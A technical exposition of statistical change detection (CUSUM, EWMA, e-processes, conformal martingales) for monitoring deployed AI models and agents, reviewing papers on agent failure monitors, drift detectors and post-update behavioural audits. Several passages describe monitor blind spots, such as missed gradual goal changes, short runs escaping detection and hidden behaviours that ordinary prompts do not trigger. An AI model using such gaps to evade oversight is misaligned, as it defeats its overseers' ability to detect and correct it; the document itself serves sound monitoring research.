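A threshold applied to each score separately can have exactly the intended false-alarm rate and still be slow to catch a small, lasting change, because it doesn't combine evidence across scores. Suppose scores are Gaussian and their mean rises by half a standard deviation. The upper three-sigma limit is then 2.5 standard deviations above the new mean, and the lower limit is 3.5 below it. Each score has a 0.64% chance of raising an alarm, so the first alarm takes 155 scores on average. Averaging could detect the shift much sooner. By the earlier formula for signed averages, the shift is three times the noise in an average of 36 independent scores.

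Averaging over a fixed window combines evidence from several scores, but the operator has to choose the window's length without knowing the size of the shift. A window of 36 scores suits a shift of half a standard deviation but is needlessly slow to detect a shift of two standard deviations.

### The moving average and the cumulative sum

Let x_t be the score at step t, measured in standard deviations from the reference mean. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is

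z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1), with z_0 = 0

A score that is m steps old has weight λ(1 − λ)^m. With λ = 0.2, the newest score has a weight of 20% and the one from ten steps earlier has about 2%. If scores are independent, the long-run standard deviation of z_t is √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is one-third for λ = 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm when z_t is about three of these standard deviations from zero. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based'' Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) credits this detector to a 1959 paper by Roberts.

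The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k makes the sum fall on average while the mean is normal. Resetting at zero stops a long normal stretch from building up a negative total that a later fault would have to cancel. The monitor keeps a second sum, with −x_t in place of x_t, to detect decreases in the mean.

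The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a simulated series whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh observation. With k = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the two statistics are:

| Observation | x_t | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
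| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 1.12 |

At observation 1 the sum would be 0 − 1.96 − 0.5 = −2.46, so it resets to zero. At observation 12 it is 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 = 5.91, which exceeds the usual threshold of 5. The EWMA exceeds its limit of 0.97 at observation 10. No single value comes near three standard deviations, and the largest, 2.14, occurs before the change.

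### How long until an alarm

The average run length is the mean number of observations before an alarm. Without a change it should be long, and after a change it should be short. The same chapter gives these values for independent Gaussian scores, with detectors that watch for shifts in both directions:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
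| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

*Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, gives the same figures for the three-sigma rule and CUSUM, and reports that the three-sigma rule becomes faster at about 2.5 standard deviations. Many operators run both methods.

For other settings, *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For a single upward sum, let Δ be the shift minus k, and let b = h + 1.166. Then

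average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²), or b² if Δ = 0

For one sum with no shift, k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives an average run length of about 940 observations. Using two sums doubles the false-alarm rate and halves the average run length, which brings it close to the 465 in the table. An operator who cares only about rises, for example in a judge's suspicion grades, can keep one sum and lower h to about 4.3 for the same false-alarm rate as two sums. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 9 observations instead of 10.4.

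A detector with an average run length of 465 observations when nothing has changed can still raise a false alarm much earlier. These run lengths are roughly exponential, so an agent run with 64 records has about a 12% chance of a false alarm. An e-process instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Short tasks also leave the sum little time to grow. A common remedy is to start it at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35 if the shift is present from the start, while the average run length without a shift falls only from 465 to 430. But that fall implies that about 8% of runs without a shift raise a false alarm within the first few observations, so a monitor that restarts the sum for every task would raise many false alarms.

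### Where the sum comes from

CUSUM follows from comparing two explanations of the data, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out. Suppose scores have density f₀ before a change and f₁ after it. The log-likelihood ratio of a score is

ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

It is positive when the score fits f₁ better. Its average is negative before the change and positive after it, so the running total of ℓ tends to fall until the change and then rise. The best guess for the time of the change is where the total was lowest, and the evidence for a change is the rise since that low point:

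W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ℓ(x_t))

If f₀ is a standard Gaussian and f₁ is the same curve shifted up by δ, then

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

Dividing by δ gives the CUSUM formula with k = δ/2, so a monitor with k = 0.5 tests for a shift of one standard deviation.

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the procedure in 1954 on intuitive grounds. In 1971 Gary Lorden, whose early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, supplied a criterion for judging it. Lorden considered all detectors whose average time to a false alarm is at least A, and measured each one's average delay for the worst possible time of change and the worst possible scores before it. As A grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

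log A/D

where D is the average of ℓ after the change, and CUSUM achieves it. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is optimal in a well-defined sense without taking A to infinity. For a Gaussian shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only log 10/0.5 = 4.6 observations to the delay.

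The proofs assume that scores are independent, that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that the designer knows both f₀ and f₁. An operator of an AI monitor rarely knows f₁ and usually has only an estimate of f₀.

### Wrong means, heavy tails and repeated errors

A detector that is sensitive to small shifts is equally sensitive to small errors in its reference mean. A mean estimated from 16 normal scores has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations. In JMP's figures, a shift of that size cuts the average run length from 370 to 281 for the three-sigma rule and from 465 to 139 for CUSUM. If the shift is really an error in the estimated mean, those alarms are all false.

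Heavy tails do more damage as the threshold rises. A score more than h + k from zero raises an alarm by itself, whatever the sum was before. For the earlier Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, such scores alone put a ceiling on the average run length:

| Threshold h, with k = 0.5 | Average run length, Gaussian scores | Average run length, Student-t scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 465 | at most 410 |
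| 8 | 9,600 | at most 1,500 |
| 10 | 71,000 | at most 2,800 |

The true Student-t figures are lower still, because several moderately large scores can also add up to an alarm. One fix is to cap (winsorise) the scores at 3, so that no single score adds more than 2.5 to the sum. A very large fault then takes an extra step or two to detect, unless the operator also keeps a threshold on single scores. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) replaces each score with the Gaussian value at the same rank. This needs a fair amount of reference data, because with 100 scores even the highest counts as only about 2.5.

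Dependence between steps inflates the sum because the same error enters it repeatedly. If a logging fault writes every record twice, each distinct score moves the sum twice as far, which is equivalent to halving the threshold to 2.5. By Siegmund's approximation, the average run length falls from 465 records to about 69, although every score is still Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation. *Distribution-Free Online Change Detection for Low-Rank Images* (2024) gives a formula in which the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold but shrinks as the variance parameter increases. That parameter is the long-run variance, which in the duplicated log is twice the variance of a single record. The accumulating error in the earlier model is worse still, since every later reading contains it and no fixed threshold keeps false alarms rare for long.

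An operator can set h from data instead of a Gaussian table. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) fixes k at half the shift to be detected, runs the CUSUM on many series resampled from normal data, and adjusts h until the average run length reaches its target. Resampling single readings destroys any dependence between neighbours, so dependent data must be resampled in blocks of consecutive readings. Neither kind of resampling can produce extremes larger than those in the original data.

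### When the sum does not rise

Recalibration can restore the false-alarm rate, but it can't help if the summed quantity still falls on average after the change. Siegmund's approximation shows how much depends on this. The table gives the average run length for two thresholds, with k = 0.5 and Gaussian scores:

| Shift | Average change in the sum per step | h = 5 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 465 | 71,000 |
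| 0.25 | −0.25 | 139 | 2,070 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 38 | 125 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 10 | 20 |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay when the sum rises on average. When the sum has no trend, it reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation, and the delay roughly triples. When the sum falls on average, it reaches the threshold only after an unusual run of high scores, much as in a false alarm, and the delay becomes 15 times as long. Raising the threshold further lengthens the delay without limit.

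With a smaller allowance, the detector catches small shifts sooner. With k = 0.25 and h at about 8.4, false alarms are as rare as with the standard settings. The delay for a shift of 0.25 falls from 139 observations to about 92, while the delay for a shift of 1 rises from about 10 to 12.

The same problem affects AI agents that store solved problems for reuse. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studied how such agents decide when a stored solution is out of date. Existing systems often count successes against failures. Suppose a solution fails 5% of the time when its facts are current and 25% after they change. A counter that adds 1 for a failure and subtracts 1 for a success, but never goes below zero, still falls by 0.5 per use on average after the change. The log-likelihood ratio gives a failure a weight of log(0.25/0.05) = 1.61 and a success log(0.75/0.95) = −0.24,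 so one failure should offset about seven successes.

With thresholds that allow one false alarm in about 160,000 uses, the seven-to-one counter detects the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as the equal-weight counter. With thresholds that allow one in 3 million, it takes 54 uses and is 13 times as fast as the equal-weight counter. A counter that never resets can fail to ever detect the change. Zhou and colleagues put the probability of never retiring the outdated solution at 89% or more for ExpeL and 50% or more for ACE, two published systems of this kind.

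In their tests on questions about edited facts, counters modelled on those systems left about half of 156 outdated solutions in use at the end, while the likelihood-ratio rule left 2%. The tests had a verifier that could determine whether each answer was right. Most monitors of deployed models have no such verifier.

### Learning the likelihood ratio

If the operator has examples of behaviour after a change, a model can learn ℓ(x) from them. A classifier trained on equal numbers of normal and changed observations estimates the probability p that a new observation is a changed one, and log(p/(1 − p)) then estimates the log-likelihood ratio. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* (2025) trains a small neural network to estimate the ratio, sums the network's output, and sets the threshold by resampling blocks of data.

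The tests used hourly data from CESNET, the Czech research network, and artificial changes in the shape of a distribution or in the dependence between readings. Either kind of change can leave the mean the same, and an ordinary CUSUM then has no upward trend to detect. The learned version took an average of 1.2 to 1.3 samples to detect a change, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a Gaussian CUSUM and 28 to 55 for a CUSUM that summed the prediction errors of a recurrent neural network.

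The improvement over the Gaussian version is at most 0.3 samples. Delays this close to one sample also mean the changes were large enough to stand out almost immediately, so the results are weak evidence about slow drift, where a cumulative sum is most useful. They are stronger evidence that summing prediction errors can be very slow to detect a change.

### Summing an agent's failures by channel

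The agent monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a paper from August 2026, also sums prediction errors, and trains only on healthy runs. It divides each step's measurements into three channels: the content of the output, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and facts about the action, such as latency. It then works as follows:

1. For each channel, a recurrent network with fixed random connections predicts the next step's measurements. Only its final linear layer is fitted to data.
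2. The surprise is the largest squared prediction error in the channel, relative to its usual size, averaged over several such networks.
3. Each channel has its own CUSUM of standardised surprise.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three sums passes a threshold, set from the highest values reached in held-out healthy runs.

Separate sums matter because the uncertainty channel has only 4 of the original 43 measurements, so a shift confined to it would barely change an overall average. Most of the monitor's advantage came from this step. A different, fully trained recurrent network did better than the original when it used the same separate sums. The threshold works like the earlier one based on task maxima, so it allows for dependence between steps.

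In a simulator, the monitor detected 71% of failures, with false alarms in 4.4% of healthy runs. The simulator's faults were designed to have distinctive patterns, so this result shows that the method can recover such patterns but doesn't show that real faults have them. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of 1,882 agent runs from another research group, the monitor ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. With false alarms capped at 5%, however, it detected only 4.8% of failures, which is no better than random alarms at the same rate.

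Much of this is because runs often ended too soon after the fault for the monitor to detect it. Of the 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault, and the monitor detected none of those. Among the 53 runs that went on for at least nine steps, it detected 51%, compared with 17% for a Mahalanobis distance that scored each step alone.

Thresholds also failed to carry over between models. A monitor calibrated on runs of Qwen2.5 7B raised false alarms in 75% of healthy Llama 3.1 8B runs on the same tasks, and its AUROC was 0.527. After recalibration on Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885.

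No monitor based on surprise at single steps detected gradual changes of goal, whereas the main monitor detected 66% to 86% of abrupt changes in four of five collections. The prediction follows the slow change, as with the Kalman filter and the biased clock, so no deviations accumulate in the sum.

Simple checks did better where they applied. One such check recomputed an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received. On one set of runs, the checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. The comparison favored the checks because they were designed using failures from those same runs. On 120 later runs, they caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms.

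### Conversations that decline from the first turn

All these detectors need a period of normal behaviour to learn from. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a case with no such period. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each took part in 30 conversations of 100 turns. Every turn reported events, such as a delivery of crates to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer.

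Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed equally easy. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the history in those easy conversations, accuracy stayed at 82% to 86% after turn 20.

The conversations meant to represent normal behaviour were therefore declining too. When accuracy was the monitored measure, most detector settings had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target. A baseline that adapted to recent turns would have followed the decline. Measures that need no answer key gave little warning. The similarity between GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as its accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, so a CUSUM set to detect a drop in similarity would have moved away from its threshold.

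Şenol then tested detectors on the versions with a correct summary, where only the difficulty of the questions changed, as planned. Şenol derived the detection rules from GPT-4o-mini's conversations and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy averaged over 20 turns raised an alarm within 33 turns of a change in 6 of 18 changing conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A design error caused part of the failure. The detector had to fill its 20-turn window and then ignored the next 20 values, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes began at turn 34.

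Şenol later repaired the detector by applying the CUSUM to single turns and using turns 1 to 30 as the reference period. The repaired version detected 14 of the 18 conversations where the difficulty changed with Llama, and 15 of 18 with Gemma. These results are post hoc, since Şenol designed the repair after seeing the first version fail. With Llama, the repaired detector also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty never changed. It also needs the correct answers, which an operator normally doesn't have. The same CUSUM applied to a measure of logical coherence, which needs no answers, detected 5 of 18 with Llama and 8 of 18 with Gemma.

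A single conversation may be too short to detect a moderate fall in accuracy. In simulations with a starting accuracy of 80%, a detector had an 80% chance of catching a change within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, while the planned changes lowered it by 10 to 30. Combining six conversations turn by turn reduced the detectable fall to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

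On the recorded conversations, a CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of planned change with both Llama and Gemma. However, each model had only two groups without a change, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Neither of Llama's did, but two groups are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%. All three models are well behind the current best, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to stronger systems.

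## Checking repeatedly without multiplying false alarms

A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, but many operators take the simpler approach of comparing each day's data with a reference sample, using an ordinary statistical test that gives a false alarm on 5% of unchanged days. Over 30 unchanged days, they can expect 1.5 false alarms. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. For a weekly test over a year, that probability is 93%.

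In practice the daily tests are not independent, because they all use the same reference sample. An unrepresentative sample can cause false alarms day after day, while a lucky one causes hardly any.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable probability of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that probability at or below 5% over 30 days, the operator runs each daily test at a false-alarm rate of 5%/30, or about 0.17%. This works no matter how the results on different days depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

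But the operator has to know the number of tests in advance, which is impossible if the monitor runs indefinitely. The operator can instead allow a false-alarm rate of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) on day t, since these rates add up to 5% over all time. By day 365, however, the rate is about 4 in 10 million, so only a very large change would raise an alarm. The correction also judges each day without using evidence from earlier days.

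### Five drift detectors over 30 days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared five common drift detectors on about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation:

- The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a feature in two samples.
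- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) are kernel tests, which use a measure of similarity between records to compare all the features at once.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records, and raises an alarm if its AUROC reaches 0.6.

In the runs without drift, each day's batch was a random sample of the same records, so every alarm was false. In the runs with drift, Singh gradually shifted the age feature over ten days. The table gives averages over five repetitions. Its detection rates are for the largest shift, 20 years, at a batch size of 200.

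| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Share of drift days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |

MMD raised few false alarms, but it also missed all four sizes of shift that Singh tried. The scale of the variables may be the reason. The census data include a sampling weight in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no rescaling step, so a 20-year change in age may have barely affected the distances between records. LSDD, which also uses kernels, did detect the shift, which suggests that the problem is the settings rather than kernel tests in general.

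Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, MMD and LSDD tests, and writes that it substantially reduced false alarms with some loss of sensitivity. The appendix doesn't support this. Its false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes, and it gives no detection rates for the corrected tests.

The supposedly uncorrected tests may have used the corrected threshold by mistake. Ten batch sizes, five repetitions and 30 days make 1,500 unchanged days, on which a test with a 5% daily false-alarm rate should raise about 75 false alarms. These tests raised only 11 (Kolmogorov–Smirnov), 9 (MMD) and 17 (LSDD). The two kernel tests, MMD and LSDD, judged each difference by comparing it with 100 random reshufflings of the data. With so few reshufflings, a difference can pass the corrected threshold only by exceeding all 100. That happens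 on about 1% of unchanged days, or 15 in 1,500, which is close to the counts for both kernel tests. This explanation is only an inference, but the experiment can't show what the correction does.

Even if the correction had worked as described, it would not have accounted for repeating the tests over 30 days. Singh divided 5% by the number of features, which limits false alarms only within a single day. (The result should be 0.36%, not the 0.7% that Singh gives.) The kernel tests didn't need this correction, because each one already combines all 14 features.

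### Calibrated thresholds for binned data

If p_j is the share of reference cases in bin j and q_j is the share of new cases, then

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) log(p_j/q_j), summed over the bins

By convention, operators treat a PSI below 0.10 as little change and one above 0.25 as significant. Singh used a threshold of 0.2. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, a paper from September 2026, explains why no fixed cutoff can be right. With n reference cases, m new cases and r bins, the quantity

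nm/(n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. Ba credits this result to Yurdakul and Naranjo and extends the theory to other measures of difference. For ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the PSI threshold is 0.34 with 100 cases in each sample and 0.034 with 1,000.

Suppose half of an agent's tool calls have always been database lookups, and the share rises to 60%. The PSI is 0.0405, which counts as little change by convention. If the reference sample is very large and the new one has 100 calls, the statistic is about 100 × 0.0405 = 4.05. That is above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for two bins, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the reference sample also has only 100 calls, accounting for its sampling error halves the statistic to 2.03, and there is no alarm. Ba calculates that with five bins and samples of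 equal size, ignoring the reference sample's sampling error raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32% per test.

The formula explains part of Singh's result. With ten bins and a large reference sample, PSI averages 9/m on unchanged data, or 0.18 for batches of 50, so values above 0.2 are common. If an alarm on any of 14 independent features counts as an alarm for the day, the formula predicts false alarms on nearly all 30 days with batches of 50. With batches of 100, it predicts only about 7 days, but Singh counted 29. The extra alarms probably come from rare values, such as uncommon countries of birth, which leave some bins nearly empty. The chi-squared approximation requires an expected count of at least 5 in every bin.

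Ba's claim that the method makes a deployed monitoring system's alarm rate known in advance holds for each window, subject to the approximation, but not for repeated tests. An accurate 5% test that runs every week still produces 2.6 false alarms a year on average. Ba acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper, gives the 93% figure for 52 weekly tests, and leaves a sequential procedure to future work. The paper also recommends controlling the share of false alarms across features, much as *GridAnchor* does for batches of cases, but this too applies only to a single period.

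### Monitoring as a series of fair bets

An e-process is a way to combine evidence from repeated checks while limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each new observation, after choosing a rule for the payoff. The rule must be fair, which means that while nothing has changed, the payoff per unit staked averages at most 1, whatever happened before. If e_t is the payoff at step t, the gambler's wealth is

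W_t = W_(t−1) × e_t, with W_0 = 1

While nothing has changed, no betting strategy can raise the average wealth above 1. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. Suppose the gambler stops betting at that point. The average wealth is still at most 1. If P is the probability of a false alarm, the cases that reach 20 contribute at least 20P to the average, so P can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

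The bound applies to the highest wealth ever reached, so the operator can check after every observation, for as long as they like, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

If each observation comes with a p-value, one possible payoff is 0.5/√p. P-values from unchanged data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the payoff averages exactly 1 and the bet is fair. Suppose the first three daily tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02.

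| Day | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 44.2 |

Wealth passes 20 on the third day. A Bonferroni correction for 30 days would have required a single p-value below 0.0017, so none of these results would have raised an alarm.

The payoff is below 1 whenever p is above 0.25, but rare large payoffs keep the average at 1. In a typical run on unchanged data, wealth therefore falls by about 18% per test. After 30 unchanged days it is typically around 0.003, so it must grow more than 6,000-fold to trigger an alarm. If every p-value after a change were 0.02, an alarm would take 7 tests, compared with 3 starting from a wealth of 1. After 1,000 unchanged days, it would take about 155.

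### Changes that come late

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, avoids this long recovery by dividing the starting wealth among bets that begin at different times. The bet that begins at step s receives a share of 1/(s(s + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. The monitor doesn't have to track each bet, because their total follows a simple rule:

M_t = e_t × (M_(t−1) + 1/(t(t + 1))), with M_0 = 0

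The total stake is still 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before, and the monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 20. A bet that begins at step 1,001 has about a millionth of the total stake, so it must grow about 20-million-fold to trigger an alarm by itself. This takes 14 tests if each p-value is 0.02.

An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can detect late changes sooner with an e-detector, a method that the statisticians Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced. A simple version gives every new bet a full unit of wealth:

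R_t = e_t × (R_(t−1) + 1), with R_0 = 0

The gambler now puts in one new unit at every step, so while nothing has changed, the total R_t is at most t on average. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when R_t reaches 1,000. On average, the total at the alarm can't exceed the number of units put in, which equals the number of steps before the alarm (the run length). Since the total at the alarm is at least 1,000, the average run length is at least 1,000 steps.

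Another version keeps only the most successful bet, so its value at each step is e_t × max(previous value, 1). If e_t is the likelihood ratio of changed to normal scores, the logarithm of this value is essentially a CUSUM. Operators who don't know those two distributions can build similar detectors from other fair payoffs.

The table compares the three methods, assuming that every p-value after the change is 0.02 and that wealth before it followed its typical path.

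| Method and threshold | Guarantee with no change | Tests to detect a change at the start | Change after 30 tests | Change after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process, 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 3 | 7 | about 155 |
| Farran's mixture, 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 3 | at most 8 | at most 14 |
| E-detector, 1,000 | Average run length of at least 1,000 tests | 6 | at most 6 | at most 6 |

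These guarantees differ a great deal over long periods. The e-detector's chance of a false alarm is at most 3% in the first 30 tests, but the limit rises to 36.5% over 365 tests, and a false alarm will eventually occur. A regulator who would withdraw a model's approval after an alarm has good reason to limit the chance of a false alarm over all time. If a monitor runs for years and staff can investigate alarms and reset it, controlling the average run length is usually more useful, because the delay in detecting a change doesn't grow the longer the monitor has been running.

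### Conformal test martingales

The bets need p-values that are valid without a Gaussian formula, and conformal p-values are a natural source. A conformal test martingale is an e-process that bets on a stream of them. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present one, like wealth in an exactly fair game.)

However, a fixed calibration set isn't enough. Each p-value is valid on average over possible calibration sets, but a gambler who bets repeatedly using the same set can learn its peculiarities. With 99 calibration scores, it would be quite ordinary for 55% of new normal scores to lie above the calibration median instead of 50%. A gambler who learned this could stake 55% of their wealth on the upper half and 45% on the lower, and would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 600 normal cases. This growth would come from sampling error in the calibration set,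 not from any change in the system.

Farran instead ranks each new value among all the values so far and breaks ties at random. While nothing changes, the resulting p-values are independent and evenly spread, so the bets stay fair. But cases that arrive after a change also join the comparison set, so the monitor has to detect the change before they stop looking unusual.

Farran's PITMonitor tracks the calibration of models that predict a probability distribution, such as a forecast of how long a task will take. For each outcome, it computes the probability that the model gave to that value or a lower one. If the model gave a 90% probability to a task finishing within an hour, and the task takes longer, the result is above 0.9. For a well-calibrated model, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests only whether their distribution stays the same, so it won't detect poor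 calibration that was present from the start. It also needs the true outcomes, which may arrive late or never.

The payoff rule comes from a histogram of past p-values, so the bets gradually favour the bins where p-values have been falling. The bets adapt slowly after a long normal history. Suppose normal p-values have filled ten bins evenly, and after a change all p-values fall in five of them. By Farran's formula, which ignores the fading of the signal, the average payoff after 100 changed cases is 1.48 if the change followed 100 normal cases and 1.09 if it followed 1,000.

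Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard drift detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams for each of three kinds of drift. Each stream had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor's detection rates were competitive with the best of the other detectors for all three kinds, but it took substantially longer to detect drift that affected only part of the input space. The other detectors ran with their default settings, so they might have done better if tuned.

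### Auditing a model after an update

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to check whether an update has changed a model's behaviour. Their test works through an ordinary programming interface, without access to the model's internals:

1. Send the same prompt to the original model and the current one.
2. Score both answers between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. Call the scores b and b′.
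3. Multiply wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where φ is a small neural network whose output always stays between −½ and ½.
4. Raise an alarm if wealth has reached 20. Otherwise, train φ further on the scores seen so far and continue with the next prompt.

If the models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the payoff averages 1 whatever the network has learned. The network can therefore use any difference in the scores, not just a change in the mean, without making the bet unfair. In principle it could also take the prompts and answers as input, as long as it learned only from earlier cases. Each payoff is below 2, so an alarm needs at least five prompts.

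Many updates change behaviour slightly, and an operator may not want an alarm for each one. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance ε and divide each payoff by e^ε. If no allowed network can detect an average difference greater than ε, the payoff before division averages at most 1 + ε. This is never more than e^ε, so the divided payoff averages at most 1 and the bet remains fair.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test on Llama detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and versions that differed more took fewer prompts to detect. To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% per audit of 4,000 prompts,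 which means at most one false alarm in the 24 audits of each model. This is consistent with the guarantee but only weak evidence for it.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, all of which made it more toxic. With ε set to the difference that a change in sampling settings would cause, the test detected all five changes. With higher tolerances, one version raised an alarm in 3 of 24 audits in two cases where its estimated difference was within the tolerance. At a true false-alarm rate of 5%, three or more alarms in 24 audits would happen about 12% of the time, so this could be chance, or the estimated difference may have been too low. In a separate test of translation quality, nearly all of 32 audits had detected a switch from Llama 3 to a better translation model after 100 prompts.

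Richter and colleagues point out that the test can't detect a hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger. The test also depends on a good behaviour score, and no established score exists for behaviours such as deception.

### Betting on an agent's steps

*E-valuator* (2025) applies an e-process to AI agents. A verifier, such as a judge, scores each step of an agent's run, and the monitor uses the scores so far to predict whether the run will fail. "No change" here means that the run will succeed. The wealth after t steps is the probability of the observed scores among failed runs divided by their probability among successful runs.

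A separate classifier for each step estimates this ratio. If π is the share of all runs that succeed and f_t is the estimated probability that this run will succeed, given its scores so far, then

wealth = (1 − f_t)/f_t × π/(1 − π)

Suppose 80% of runs succeed. When the classifier gives a run a 30% chance of success, the wealth is 0.7/0.3 × 4 = 9.3, which is too low for an alarm. At 15%, the wealth is 22.7, and the monitor can stop the run. *E-valuator* reports better detection and better control of false alarms than other strategies across six datasets and three agents. It also reports that stopping bad runs early saves tokens.

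A later comparison is less favourable to E-valuator. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested it against a single threshold on the verifier's raw score. They set that threshold from labelled calibration runs, with a guarantee that holds either on average or with high confidence, much like the two versions of the rank rule. They tested two versions of E-valuator. The "anytime" version uses Ville's threshold, and the other sets its threshold from the highest wealth reached in held-out successful runs.

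In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B solved mathematics problems step by step, and a model trained to check mathematical reasoning scored each step. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%. The anytime version detected the most wrong solutions at low false-alarm targets, but on Mistral its false-alarm rate exceeded the targets of 5% and 10% per solution. Ville's inequality is exact only for the true probability ratio, which the classifiers estimate. Mistral's small number of correct solutions may have made that estimate worse. The other three methods met their targets.

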